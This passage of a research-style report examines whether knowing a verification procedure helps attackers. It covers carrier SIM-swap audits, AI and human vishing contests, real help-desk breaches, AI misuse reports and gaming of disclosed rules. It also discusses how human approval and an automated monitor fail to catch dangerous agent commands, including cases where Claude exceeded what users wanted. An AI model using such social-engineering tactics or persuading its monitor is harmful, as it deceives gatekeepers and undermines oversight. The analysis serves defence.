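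Some agents also helped callers with the answers. One at AT&T revealed the month of the last payment, let the caller guess the day several times, and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer. At US Mobile, agents gave away all or part of a billing or email address on eight occasions. They could do this because their screens showed the customer's details before the caller had proved their identity.

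### What the procedure was worth to the callers

At the large carriers, an attacker had to know the questions in advance to have the answers ready, so reading the procedure should help most with this kind of check. But the audit had no comparison group of unprepared callers. Such callers would have heard the questions during their first failed call and could have prepared for a second, so a published list might have saved an attacker one phone call.

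The smaller carriers mostly asked for facts that are easy to find in public records. The assistants didn't look them up, and 11 of their 20 requests to these carriers failed. A real attacker who knew the questions might have succeeded in many of those cases, so the 45% success rate is a poor estimate of how often a well-prepared caller would have got through. Lee and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. The assistants also didn't fake the number they were calling from or ask to speak to a manager.

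The audit covered only prepaid accounts, which people can open without a credit check. The researchers later tried one contract account at each of the three large carriers and saw tentative signs of stronger checks, but three accounts are too few to confirm this.

After showing that the carriers' procedures were weak, Lee and colleagues advised the carriers to publish them. Publication would let customers judge their own risk and give agents more reason to treat every caller alike. The advice makes sense alongside their other recommendations, which were to drop the insecure questions, limit repeated attempts, and hide customers' details from agents until the caller has passed the check. An attacker would learn little from the published procedures if only PINs and one-time codes remained.

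### Five years of changes

In January 2020, T-Mobile told the researchers that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, began work on new rules in September 2021 and adopted them in November 2023. Lee and colleagues count more than 50 citations of their study in the rules.

The FCC (2023) order requires carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number and to notify them immediately whenever someone requests a move. It also requires staff training, a process for handling failed authentication attempts, and safeguards that keep employees from seeing customer information until the caller has been authenticated. Those safeguards would have prevented most of the hints, because agents would not have had details such as the customer's address on screen.

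The FCC initially delayed several provisions of the new rules indefinitely. On 5 July 2024, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024), it postponed compliance with all of them until the White House budget office had finished a review, so carriers still did not have to follow any of the rules five years after the researchers' calls.

### Phone contests at DEF CON

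Every summer at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, teams compete by phoning real companies from a soundproof booth in front of an audience. JC and Stephanie Carruthers, who test companies' defences professionally, run the contest. They said in *Inside DEF CON’s Social Engineering Village*, a 2025 podcast episode from DeleteMe, that teams research their assigned company for weeks and then have 22 minutes to make as many calls as they can. Teams score points for objectives such as learning which antivirus program the company uses or getting an employee to open a harmless web page.

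The organisers of DEF CON's vishing competition don't warn the target companies, because a warning could change the result. They also forbid contestants to ask for passwords or personal data, frighten people, or impersonate the police (McKay, 2024, *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks*). Criminals do all of these things, so the rules make the contestants' job harder in some ways, but they also restrict the contest to information that employees may never have learned to protect.

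In 2024, the Carrutherses competed against an AI caller built by Lisa Flynn and Perry Carpenter, and narrowly won. Stephanie Carruthers told Kosinski, in *Scam (increasingly) likely*, that she expected to win easily until she heard the AI switch voices and tactics between calls and persuade people to visit websites. Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, an account from the losing side, gives the humans 1,500 points and the AI 1,450, although the AI met 17 objectives and the humans only 12. The humans averaged 125 points per objective against the AI's 85, because their cover story got them to the valuable objectives early. The AI would have won if the point values had been slightly different.

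Carpenter wrote this on the blog of KnowBe4, a company that sells training against such calls, and was not neutral about the AI's performance. But the organisers also describe a close match, and Stephanie Carruthers had no obvious reason to flatter the opponent. One match between two teams calling different people can't establish which kind of caller is better, but it does show that an AI could already compete with experienced professionals on live calls to people who weren't expecting a test.

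The 2025 conference added a contest between AI callers, in which team members were not allowed to speak during the calls. Five teams competed, according to *Hacking the Human Voice*, an account by DirectDefense, the security firm that won. Wintermeyer, who watched from the audience, was less impressed by the technology. *Vishing* reports that many of the AI callers took several seconds to reply, some kept repeating a question, and one insulted the person it had called, though one got someone to open a web address. DirectDefense reports that its own caller also got someone to open a web address and replied in under 0.8 seconds, so the delays were already avoidable in 2025.

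In another round that year, human contestants pretended to be machines and announced at the start that the call was automated. Wintermeyer reports that many people answered anyway, and some gave the supposed machine commands, such as telling it to repeat itself. As in the ViKing experiment, people cooperated with a caller they believed was artificial.

The available account of the 2026 contest comes from a spectator at OneSource, an IT company. *What DEF CON 34's social engineering challenge revealed* describes some employees who explained their security training to the caller, including the rule against giving out sensitive information, and then said which communication software the company used and what happened when someone lost a laptop. These employees remembered the rule but didn't think it covered the question. OneSource gives no scores, so this could describe most of the calls or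 just the most memorable ones.

### What a contest score leaves out

According to Kosinski, all 14 teams in the main contest met at least some of their objectives. This is strong evidence that a determined caller can get something out of most large companies, but it doesn't show how often staff refuse, because teams can keep calling until someone talks and their scores don't count refusals. The high-school team in DeleteMe's episode got an immediate refusal on one call, then reached someone at the next number who answered everything without checking who was calling.

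Wintermeyer estimated that about 30% of calls in the 2025 contest ended quickly. If calls were independent and each had a 30% chance of failing, three in a row would fail less than 3% of the time. A company whose employees usually hang up on such callers could still appear defenseless in the contest results.

The scores are even less informative about skipped checks. A shop assistant who tells a stranger which browser the tills use may never have been told to verify callers, and so would have had no check to skip. Help desk staff do have to verify callers, and Stephanie Carruthers told Kosinski that her team at IBM had succeeded every time a client hired it to talk a help desk into resetting a password. This is the most relevant result from anyone connected with the contest, but also one of the hardest to interpret, because she didn't say how many tests there were, a test may have involved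 several calls, and companies that pay for one may already suspect a problem.

One of those clients used a rotating code word, and her team got an employee to reveal it. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the code word is a key, and the company can replace it easily. But every employee knows it and can reveal it. A code sent to one employee's registered phone is harder to get by calling around the company.

The contests also give weak evidence that inside knowledge helps. Wintermeyer noticed that weaker teams didn't know the company's own terms, while the best sounded like colleagues because they had learned how branches refer to themselves. One contestant got through an automated phone menu using an employee number visible in an Instagram photo. But teams that do more research may also be better at talking to people, and nobody randomly chose half the teams to receive a company's procedures, so we can't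 tell how much the knowledge itself helped.

Employees sometimes stopped calls that had started well for the contestant. A Southwest Airlines employee answered several questions, realised he had said too much, hung up and reported the call himself. The organisers at first suspected that an audience member had tipped off the company.

### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

An agent can follow the whole procedure and still fail to notice a forged document. This is a miss rather than a skipped check, so it raises p in the pass-rate formula, not s. Misses become more common when there is seldom anything to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in a task that resembled baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a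 hundred did.

Most gatekeepers are closer to the second condition. In the inspection game described earlier, attacks settled at one in 200 requests. Someone who has approved hundreds of honest requests in a row has learned, correctly, that the next one is almost certainly honest too. The experiment used pictures, and its numbers won't hold for phone calls or invoices, but it shows that a test with many planted fakes can greatly underestimate how often staff miss fakes in everyday work.

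Airport screeners have done worse than Wolfe's volunteers. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests, a failure rate of 96%. The investigators worked for the same department as the screeners and may have known the procedures well. There was no comparison group of testers without that knowledge, so the failure rate doesn't measure how much it helped. The rate also combines failures from skipped steps, missed objects and equipment limitations.

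Training is the usual response to results like these. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested it on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, and randomly assigned some employees to receive training after falling for one. Trained employees failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The researchers also found no significant link between how recently someone had completed the yearly security course and how likely they were to fail.

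Skipping a callback differs from clicking a link in an email, because a callback is a definite step that a supervisor can check afterwards. Training people to follow a specific step may work better than training them to be suspicious. But the carriers' agents presumably had some training in verifying callers too, and Lee and colleagues concluded that training needs to be backed by technical safeguards.

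### People who approve an AI agent's actions

By default, Claude Code asked programmers for permission before running commands or modifying files, and many of them answered dozens of these prompts a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. The company's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

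A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped reading, because the rate depends mostly on how many commands should be approved, and in ordinary programming most should be. Suppose 5 commands in 1,000 are dangerous. A programmer who reads every command and rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.5%, and one who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Someone who rejects one command in ten at random approves only 90%, but still lets through about 90% of the dangerous ones.

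Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This suggests they read the plans. But a programmer may reject a plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, and they seldom have that kind of preference about whether Claude runs a test. Some of the difference would therefore exist even if people read both with equal care.

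The better evidence comes from prompts with a known right answer. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click through them from the start.

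If the testers treated the planted command like any other, the 13.6% directly measures how often this check works. The figure could be too low for real work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose, were in an environment built for the study, and may have assumed that nothing there could do any harm. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since the study supported its decision to replace most of the prompts with an automated check called auto mode. Even so, programmers on real projects would have to catch such commands nearly four times as often as the testers did to catch half of them.

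A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Approval rates leave out actions that ran without a prompt. The people most annoyed by prompts are probably the most likely to turn them off, so those who still see them may be relatively patient.

Auto mode, in which a second model decides whether each command may run, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of those it missed. In an earlier, harder test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic conceded at the time that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone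 who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes.

The second model sees what the user wrote and the action Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude could not persuade the second model to make a bad decision, and in the company's tests, including them made that model's decisions worse. Human approvers usually get the request and the argument for it together. A finance department could have someone check the account number and the contract before reading why the payment is urgent, but it would need to test whether that helped.

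An automated check could also improve human review by filtering out most of the harmless commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of the dangerous commands and 0.4% of the harmless ones, which was its false-alarm rate in an earlier test on Anthropic employees' work. About 18% of the blocked commands would then be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all commands. If Wolfe's result carries over to reading commands, a person who reviewed only the blocked commands would miss a smaller share of the dangerous ones they saw.

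## What recorded attacks show about procedure knowledge and AI

No one can run a controlled experiment in which some real criminals know a help desk's procedure and others don't. Outsiders learn about real attacks from police, courts, victims, AI companies and security vendors, each of which sees only part of what happened. The important details in each case are whether the attacker knew the gatekeeper's procedure, whether staff followed it, and whether the attacker used AI. Many of these details are unknown for the best-known phone attacks.

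| Case | Did the attacker know the procedure? | Did staff follow it? | Did the attacker use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered Spider's help-desk calls | Yes, from earlier calls | No figures | None mentioned in the official description of the calls |
| Clorox, 2023 | Unknown | No, according to Clorox | No sign of it |
| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | Unknown, but had an employee's details | Unknown | Unknown |
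| Odido, 2026 | Knew the company's internal vocabulary | Unknown | The voice was human |
| Hedge funds, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Reported, without published evidence |

### Calls made to learn the steps

The clearest evidence that criminals will work to learn a procedure comes from Scattered Spider, a group that attacks large companies, often through the contractors that run their help desks. In July 2025, the FBI, CISA and partner agencies updated their warning about the group with findings from investigations as recent as that June. The group had begun with phishing messages sent to many people and had since moved towards phone calls aimed at chosen employees. Over several calls, its members learn the steps of a password reset, then collect an employee's details and request a reset.

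Criminals who call to learn the steps presumably think it is worth the trouble. The group gets personal details from social media, leaked databases and commercial research tools, and the order of its calls suggests that it learns the steps first so that it knows which details to look for. This fits the earlier argument that procedure knowledge matters most when an attacker has to prepare evidence in advance.

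The group managed without a published procedure, but with a page like Northwestern's it would not have needed the first calls. An odd call about how resets work can make help desk staff suspicious, but they don't see a stranger reading a web page. An organisation that publishes its steps may therefore lose some early warnings. The number depends on how often staff notice and report such calls, for which the agencies give no figures.

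The group keeps studying a company after breaking in. The agencies describe members searching for instructions on remote access, reading staff messages to see whether anyone has detected them, and joining the conference calls where the company plans its response.

The agencies pooled many investigations and published no success rates. Their description shows what the callers tried to learn, but not how many help desks refused them or whether callers who had learned the steps did better than those who hadn't.

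The attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer, which expected to lose about £300 million in profit as a result, seems to have followed a similar course. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that the attackers got in through a sophisticated impersonation that involved a third party. He said they had posed as a particular person and had that person's details, rather than simply asking for a new password. His account suggests that the attackers had prepared for questions, but it doesn't show what staff asked them or whether they had learned the questions beforehand.

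### Clorox and the questions nobody asked

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, says its attackers needed no preparation. After the attack in August 2023, Clorox shut down some of its systems and ran short of products to sell. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, which ran its IT help desk, for $380 million. About $50 million was for repairing the damage, and the rest was for goods that Clorox couldn't ship.

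According to SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack*, Clorox alleges that Cognizant's agents ignored established procedures and, over several calls, reset passwords and the second login step without checking who was calling. *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, describes one of three partial transcripts in the complaint, in which the caller mentions having no password and the agent offers to provide one. The agents allegedly didn't ask for details such as an employee number or a manager's name.

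If that is right, the skip rate on those calls was 100%, and knowing the procedure did not help the caller. A caller who had studied it might even have wasted time finding an employee number that the agents never asked for. It was useful to know that the agents would not check, but a caller can learn that by asking for a password. Maxie Reynolds, a social-engineering specialist with no part in the case, told Reuters that the hackers "just tried what typically works".

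The questions the agents skipped might not have stopped the attackers for long, since they were only knowledge-based verification. If the agents had insisted on answers, the attackers would have had a reason to learn the questions, as Scattered Spider did elsewhere. Press reports at the time linked that group to the Clorox attack, but SecurityWeek notes that nobody has confirmed this.

Cognizant rejects the blame. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's own defences inept. These replies are mostly about who was responsible for security, with little about what the agents did on the phone. Clorox chose which parts of the conversations to include in its complaint, and Reynolds warned that nobody can judge the case fairly without the full transcripts.

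Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* on 25 March 2026 that a California judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation and let most of the lawsuit continue. That decision doesn't establish that the agents skipped the checks, and the courts have not settled the question.

### The calls to Odido

The attack on Odido, a Dutch telecoms company, is unusually well documented because the police have a recording of the call used in it. In February 2026, a criminal group called ShinyHunters stole personal data on 6.2 million people. It demanded a million euros and published the data after Odido refused to pay. The data included bank account and passport numbers, according to *Odido Data Breach*, an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a service that lets people check whether their data has leaked.

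According to the police account in Rotterdam.nieuws.nl's *Nederland* (2026), a caller claiming to be from Odido's IT department asked a customer-service employee to log in to an internal system, not to reset anything, so that he could fix a problem. He used so much internal terminology that the employee took him for a colleague and entered a username, password and verification code on a copy of Odido's login page. He then said he had solved the problem, and the two thanked each other and hung up.

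The verification code was a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, but the caller could still persuade the employee to share it. A login method that doesn't work on a copied page would prevent the employee from giving it away like this.

The caller knew how Odido's IT staff talk. IamExpat's *Odido breach* reports that the authorities say his English IT jargon may point to work experience in IT or close knowledge of help desks. He had also phoned Odido several times before he succeeded, so he may have picked up some of the terms from its employees. The police have not mentioned a published procedure. At DEF CON, too, the best callers sounded like colleagues, and that is hard to learn from a web page that tells customers how to prove their identity.

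Whether the employee broke a rule is also unclear. Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026) reports that a first call had raised suspicion, and that Odido had warned staff about possible fraud. The second call, a day later, still worked. This is less surprising given the ViKing experiment, where a third of the most strongly warned group still gave information away. A caller can succeed if the warning fails on just one employee who answers the phone.

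Odido noticed the intrusion quickly but misjudged it. In NL Times' *Odido only noticed theft of 6.2 million people’s data* (2026), its chief executive, Tisha van Lammeren, said the company blocked the employee's account within an hour. By then the attackers had downloaded the data without setting off an alarm. Odido and an outside security firm examined the traces the same day and concluded that nothing had been stolen. They learned otherwise when ShinyHunters got in touch two days later. In May, two Dutch regulators were still investigating whether Odido had protected its customer systems adequately. Their findings may show what staff were supposed to do when someone from IT called.

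This case has better evidence on AI use than most. Hart van Nederland's *Politie laat stem horen van verdachte achter grote hack bij Odido* (2026) reports that a voice expert concluded the caller's voice was real and not AI-generated. Troy Hunt, the security researcher who runs Have I Been Pwned, described the attack as "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page". The expert's finding applies only to the voice. The caller could still have used a chatbot to research Odido or prepare his story, and no recording would reveal it. Antoniuk's *Dutch police trace Odido telco cyberattack to suspected local accomplice* reported in July that police were still trying to identify him. By mid-September they had received more than 120 tips after broadcasting his voice, according to Hart van Nederland's *120 tips binnengekomen na delen geluidsfragment Odido-hacker* (2026), but had not announced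 an arrest. Until someone examines the suspects' devices, Hunt's "no AI" is only a reasonable reading of the known facts.

Hunt's remark appears in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal* (Whittaker, 2026). Whittaker, a journalist who has covered phone-based hacking for years and has heard from hacking groups about their methods, writes that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI, although it may make such attacks easier for less skilled people in future. This is a reporter's judgement, not a count, but Whittaker isn't selling a defence against these attacks.

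The published story of the Odido attack has also changed. Security Management's *Odido hack begon met phishingmail en neptelefoontjes van ict afdeling*, citing sources of the Dutch broadcaster NOS, reports that the attackers first stole passwords by email, then phoned several employees to get them to approve a login. In the later police account, one employee typed in everything during a call. The dates conflict too. Hart van Nederland puts the successful call on 6 February, but van Lammeren says the attackers downloaded the data on 5 February. Anyone who classifies attacks from early news reports will get some of them wrong.

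### How the hedge-fund calls became AI attacks

In early August 2026, callers tried to break into several of the largest American hedge funds. Claims Journal's *Major Hedge Funds Targeted in Wave of Attempted Cyberattacks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, names Point72, Millennium, Two Sigma and Citadel. Point72 told investors that it had been attacked and that early indications were that the attackers had taken no client information. Two Sigma said it had stopped the attempt. Millennium and Citadel declined to comment.

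Bloomberg's evidence for artificial voices is a single sentence, attributed to unnamed people, which says the attack involved vishing, "in which cyber criminals use technology to mimic voices". This could mean that the callers imitated someone's voice. It could equally be a poor explanation of the word "vishing", since most vishing needs only a person and a phone. The report cites no recording or analysis, and Two Sigma's statement mentions vishing but not AI.

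Two company executives talked to Bloomberg about AI in general terms, but neither described what happened in these calls. Vinod Paul, whose firm provides cybersecurity to hedge funds, said that attackers who could once target 50 organisations can now target 1,000, and that they can copy a speaker's voice. Will Wilson, who runs a company that finds software flaws, said AI had made large-scale attacks possible.

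The uncertainty disappeared as others retold the story. Cohen (2026), in *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks*, credited Bloomberg and added no new evidence, but stated at the top that hackers had used "AI voice cloning". A day later, on the same website, Randall (2026), in *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier*, presented the calls alongside a survey from Mutare, a voice security company. Randall also stated Paul's estimate as fact, referring to "AI tools that allow hackers to target 1,000 entities at once".

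The callers may well have used AI, since voice cloning is cheap and hedge-fund managers who speak in public leave plenty of recordings to copy. But the published evidence doesn't show whether the voices were AI-generated or human. In the Odido case, the police had a recording analysed and found that the voice was human.

Paul's claim about scale is also plausible, though criminals have other ways to reach many companies. In September 2026, the security firm Arctic Wolf described a wave of calls from people posing as IT support, mostly to directors, vice presidents and other executives. Markovic (2026), in *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access*, reports that the firm found hundreds of web addresses imitating real companies. An operator handled each victim manually, and Markovic doesn't mention AI in describing the calls. Bloomberg cites a June 2026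 Google report on similar attacks against law firms, in some of which people walked into offices pretending to be IT workers.

### Why breaches are a biased sample

Successful attacks are far more likely to become public than failed ones. A company has to tell its customers when someone steals their data, but it rarely publishes anything about a caller who gave up partway through the identity questions. This makes it hard to learn from breaches how much knowing a procedure helps an attacker.

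Suppose 900 of 1,000 attackers learn the procedure first and 100 don't, and 5% of each group succeed. Learning the procedure makes no difference in this example, but the public hears about 45 breaches by attackers who knew it and five by attackers who didn't. That 90% share looks like strong evidence that knowing the procedure helps. Researchers would also need data on the 950 failures to tell whether it does, and those mostly stay in help-desk logs, if anyone recorded them.

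Victims also have reasons to describe an attack in a particular way. Marks and Spencer's chairman said its attacker was sophisticated, which makes the company look less careless for letting a criminal in. Clorox has the opposite incentive, because its case against Cognizant is stronger if the attack was simple. Both descriptions may still be accurate.

The number of attacks that the press describes as AI-powered is a poor guide to how many used AI. Reports may overstate AI use because security companies sell more protection when attacks seem new, and headlines about AI attract more attention than headlines about phone calls. Reports may also miss AI use because victims usually can't tell whether a caller prepared with a chatbot, and even a careful investigator may have only the call as evidence.

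### What AI companies see: recruiters and editors

AI companies can fill part of this gap because they can examine how people used their models. Their threat reports can show that someone used AI, but they usually include less about what happened on the gatekeeper's side.

Several of these reports deal with recruitment. A job advertisement is a kind of published procedure, since it lists what the recruiter will look for. North Korea has for years placed workers under false identities in remote jobs at Western companies. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes North Korean users drafting cover letters and researching jobs and salaries with its Gemini model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes accounts that produced résumés to fit particular job descriptions, a pattern consistent with the North Korean schemes. Anthropic's threat intelligence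 report of August 2025 says that North Korean operators used Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the work at large American companies, although they seemed unable to write code or professional English without it.

Of the recorded cases, these come closest to a model using published criteria to help someone get past a human check. The criteria were public, the application was mostly text, and nothing suggests that the recruiters skipped their usual assessment. The theory predicts that knowing a procedure helps most under these conditions.

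But the model probably contributed the skills the recruiter was testing for, rather than knowledge of the criteria. Anyone can read a job advertisement, and ordinary applicants also fit their résumés to it. According to Anthropic, North Korean IT workers used to need years of training before they could hold such jobs, and AI has removed that bottleneck. The identity check failed, and a better technical interview would not necessarily have fixed that. The reports don't say how many applications recruiters rejected, so they give no pass rate with or without AI.

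In a more recent case, the people doing the checking were editors. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind an Iranian influence campaign. The Record reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators invented seven journalists, and that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

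The articles were actually published, and the editors who accepted them failed to notice that their authors didn't exist. But the count of 100 is not a count of such failures. It includes republished articles, which may have needed no new decision, and an outlet that had accepted a writer once may have checked the next article less closely. It also leaves out rejections. An editor who judged only the writing may have applied the outlet's standards correctly, since most submission guidelines cover the article and few ask for proof that the author is real.

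Propagandists did much the same before ChatGPT existed. In July 2020, the Daily Beast exposed a network of at least 19 invented commentators on Middle Eastern politics, who had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications. Editors were therefore already accepting such articles. The two campaigns had different aims and approached different outlets, so comparing their numbers doesn't measure what AI contributed. ChatGPT most likely reduced the labour involved, because one person can now write as several invented journalists in fluent English.

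### A marketplace where software hires people

A model has no face of its own to show on a video call and cannot visit an office in person, but it could hire someone to do these things. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman.ai, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could pay people to do tasks. On 20 February, they collected all 303 publicly visible job postings, covering the site's first two weeks. The median pay was $25 per worker.

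Of the 303 postings, 99 (32.7%) came through channels meant for software. Mehta and Deshkumar note that this doesn't prove an AI wrote them, because people can use those channels too. Some accounts show other signs of automation. One posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names including "Claude". But a simple script can post that quickly, and anyone can choose that name. The true share of automated postings could also be higher than 32.7%, since software can use the ordinary website too.

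Both researchers classified every posting independently and agreed well on which ones were relevant to security (a kappa of 0.86, on the same scale that Chance and Chang used). They sorted these into six types of abuse, such as creating accounts in bulk and gathering information about places or people. They drew the categories broadly. The information-gathering type includes a request for geotagged photographs of a glacier, and both researchers marked a request to bring a cold soft drink to a man in Barcelona as security-relevant. The paper's totals also don't quite match, with 35 postings in the six types but 51 counted as abusive in a test of simple filters.

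Four postings are directly relevant to recruiters because they sought people to stand in for someone else professionally. The most explicit offered $60 an hour for about 30 hours to represent another person's profile in job interviews and daily team communication. A related posting from the same source drew 72 applications. A stand-in would get past an interviewer who insists on seeing a face, unless the interviewer also compares the face with an identity document. The explicit posting came through the ordinary website, so a human fraudster may well have written it. Nobody knows whether a stand-in ever attended an interview.

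Seven harmless postings from one automated system are more relevant to procedure knowledge. The task was to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address, where software would collect it. In Scattered Spider's first calls, someone similarly phoned an organisation to find out how it worked. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that workers could unknowingly make such calls for an attacker, because each would see only a small, innocent-looking request. They found no posting that used the site in this way.

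The paper also reports little sign that the site's customers got much done. Only between 0.8% and 2.4% of the 12,049 places for workers were filled, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Of 37 postings marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it, and sent proof, but never received a reply or any money. Some requesters may therefore have got work without officially hiring anyone, in which case the low figures would understate how much was done. The site was also only two weeks old, and more than half of the postings dated from its first five days.

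## Field studies of predictable and randomized checks

Recorded attacks can't show how much an attacker gains by knowing a procedure, because failed attempts mostly go unrecorded. Economists have come closer to measuring this by studying other checks, on phone users in Kenya, polluters in the United States, fish sellers in Chile and drivers in India. None of the studies involved AI attackers or help desks, but three randomly varied what people knew or could predict, which research on AI has not yet done.

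### Cash deposits and the $10,000 line

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The Treasury set this threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. FinCEN's director has told lawmakers that Treasury leaders are discussing the threshold, but a related rule proposal did not increase it, according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

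Anyone who knows the reporting threshold can try to stay below it. Splitting a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report is called structuring. It is a crime even if the money is legal, and PolicyRisk's summary of the federal penalties lists both structuring and helping someone else to do it as offences.

This makes the public threshold much less useful to a money launderer. Banks must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect structuring, so a customer who avoids the routine report may trigger a more damaging one. But a restaurant may honestly deposit $9,000 every Friday. According to AML Intelligence, new FinCEN guidance tells banks that a sum close to the threshold is "not information sufficient to require the filing of a SAR". The bank needs some reason to think the customer meant to avoid the routine report.

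Nobody can easily measure how much cash people split into smaller deposits, because banks suspect some honest customers and miss some people who do split their cash. The offence and the special reports show that structuring is a familiar problem, but not how much less of it there would be if the threshold were secret.

FinCEN sometimes changes the cash-reporting threshold for particular places. Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) describes an order covering certain businesses in eight counties of Texas and New Mexico. Until 1 March 2027, these businesses must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 and verify customers' identity for certain transactions. Someone who knows only the $10,000 threshold could make a smaller transaction without expecting it to be reported. But the order is public, so someone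 whose AI model looks up the current rules before each attempt would be less likely to miss it.

### Hidden and disclosed rules in Kenya

Some Kenyan lenders decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) imitated such a lender with an app that recorded phone use. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi. In the main part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week if their phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner.

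The researchers randomly chose who would see the rule. One group learned only the target and the reward. The other also received the formula, which showed, for example, how many shillings each call added, and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. Nobody who had seen the formula for a target later received that target with the formula hidden.

The researchers also compared two kinds of rule. The standard rule used the behaviours that best predicted the target when nobody had a reason to change them. To build a rule that resisted gaming, the researchers first paid people to change single behaviours, such as the number of texts they sent, and measured how much people responded. They then chose the formula that should make the smallest errors after people had reacted to it. In the rule for income, this cut the weight on texts sent, which are easy to change, by almost three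 quarters.

The table gives the typical gap between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all targets.

| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Built to resist gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rule's error 23% larger, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The researchers estimated that the rule built to resist gaming, when disclosed, had an error 9.3% larger than the hidden standard rule's, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Compared with its own hidden version, the resistant rule's error rose by about 11%. An earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gave a figure of about 8% instead of 9.3%.

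Among participants who couldn't see the rule, only 38.5% of estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that earned money, compared with 75.4% among those who could. Most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance individually, but the overall pattern is clear. This is the best evidence so far that reading a rule, and not just wanting to pass, causes gaming.

The size of the effect is specific to this experiment. Phone use predicted the targets poorly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income, so payments were very inaccurate even when the rules were hidden. Participants had nothing to lose by trying, and the researchers had already discussed with them how to change each behaviour. Payment error also doesn't measure how many people pass a check, so a 23% larger error doesn't mean that 23% more impostors would get through a help desk.

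Someone with more time and phones may be able to discover a hidden rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, worked out its rule, and took $30,000 in a day. AI could shorten the analysis, but the fraudster would still need the cards and a believable history of phone use on each.

Lenders often respond to gaming by retraining their rule on recent data. This can fail because customers then adapt to the new rule. In a simulation the researchers designed to illustrate the problem, the rule was still switching between two bad versions after a thousand rounds. In another, based on the Kenyan data, retraining did almost as well as the gaming-resistant rule after about four rounds, then got worse. A fraud desk that rewrites its criteria after every wave of fraud could also keep switching between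 bad criteria.

### Pollution on the days nobody measures

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many air-quality stations measure particles on only one day in six, and publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found that the air around 1,193 such stations held 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days.

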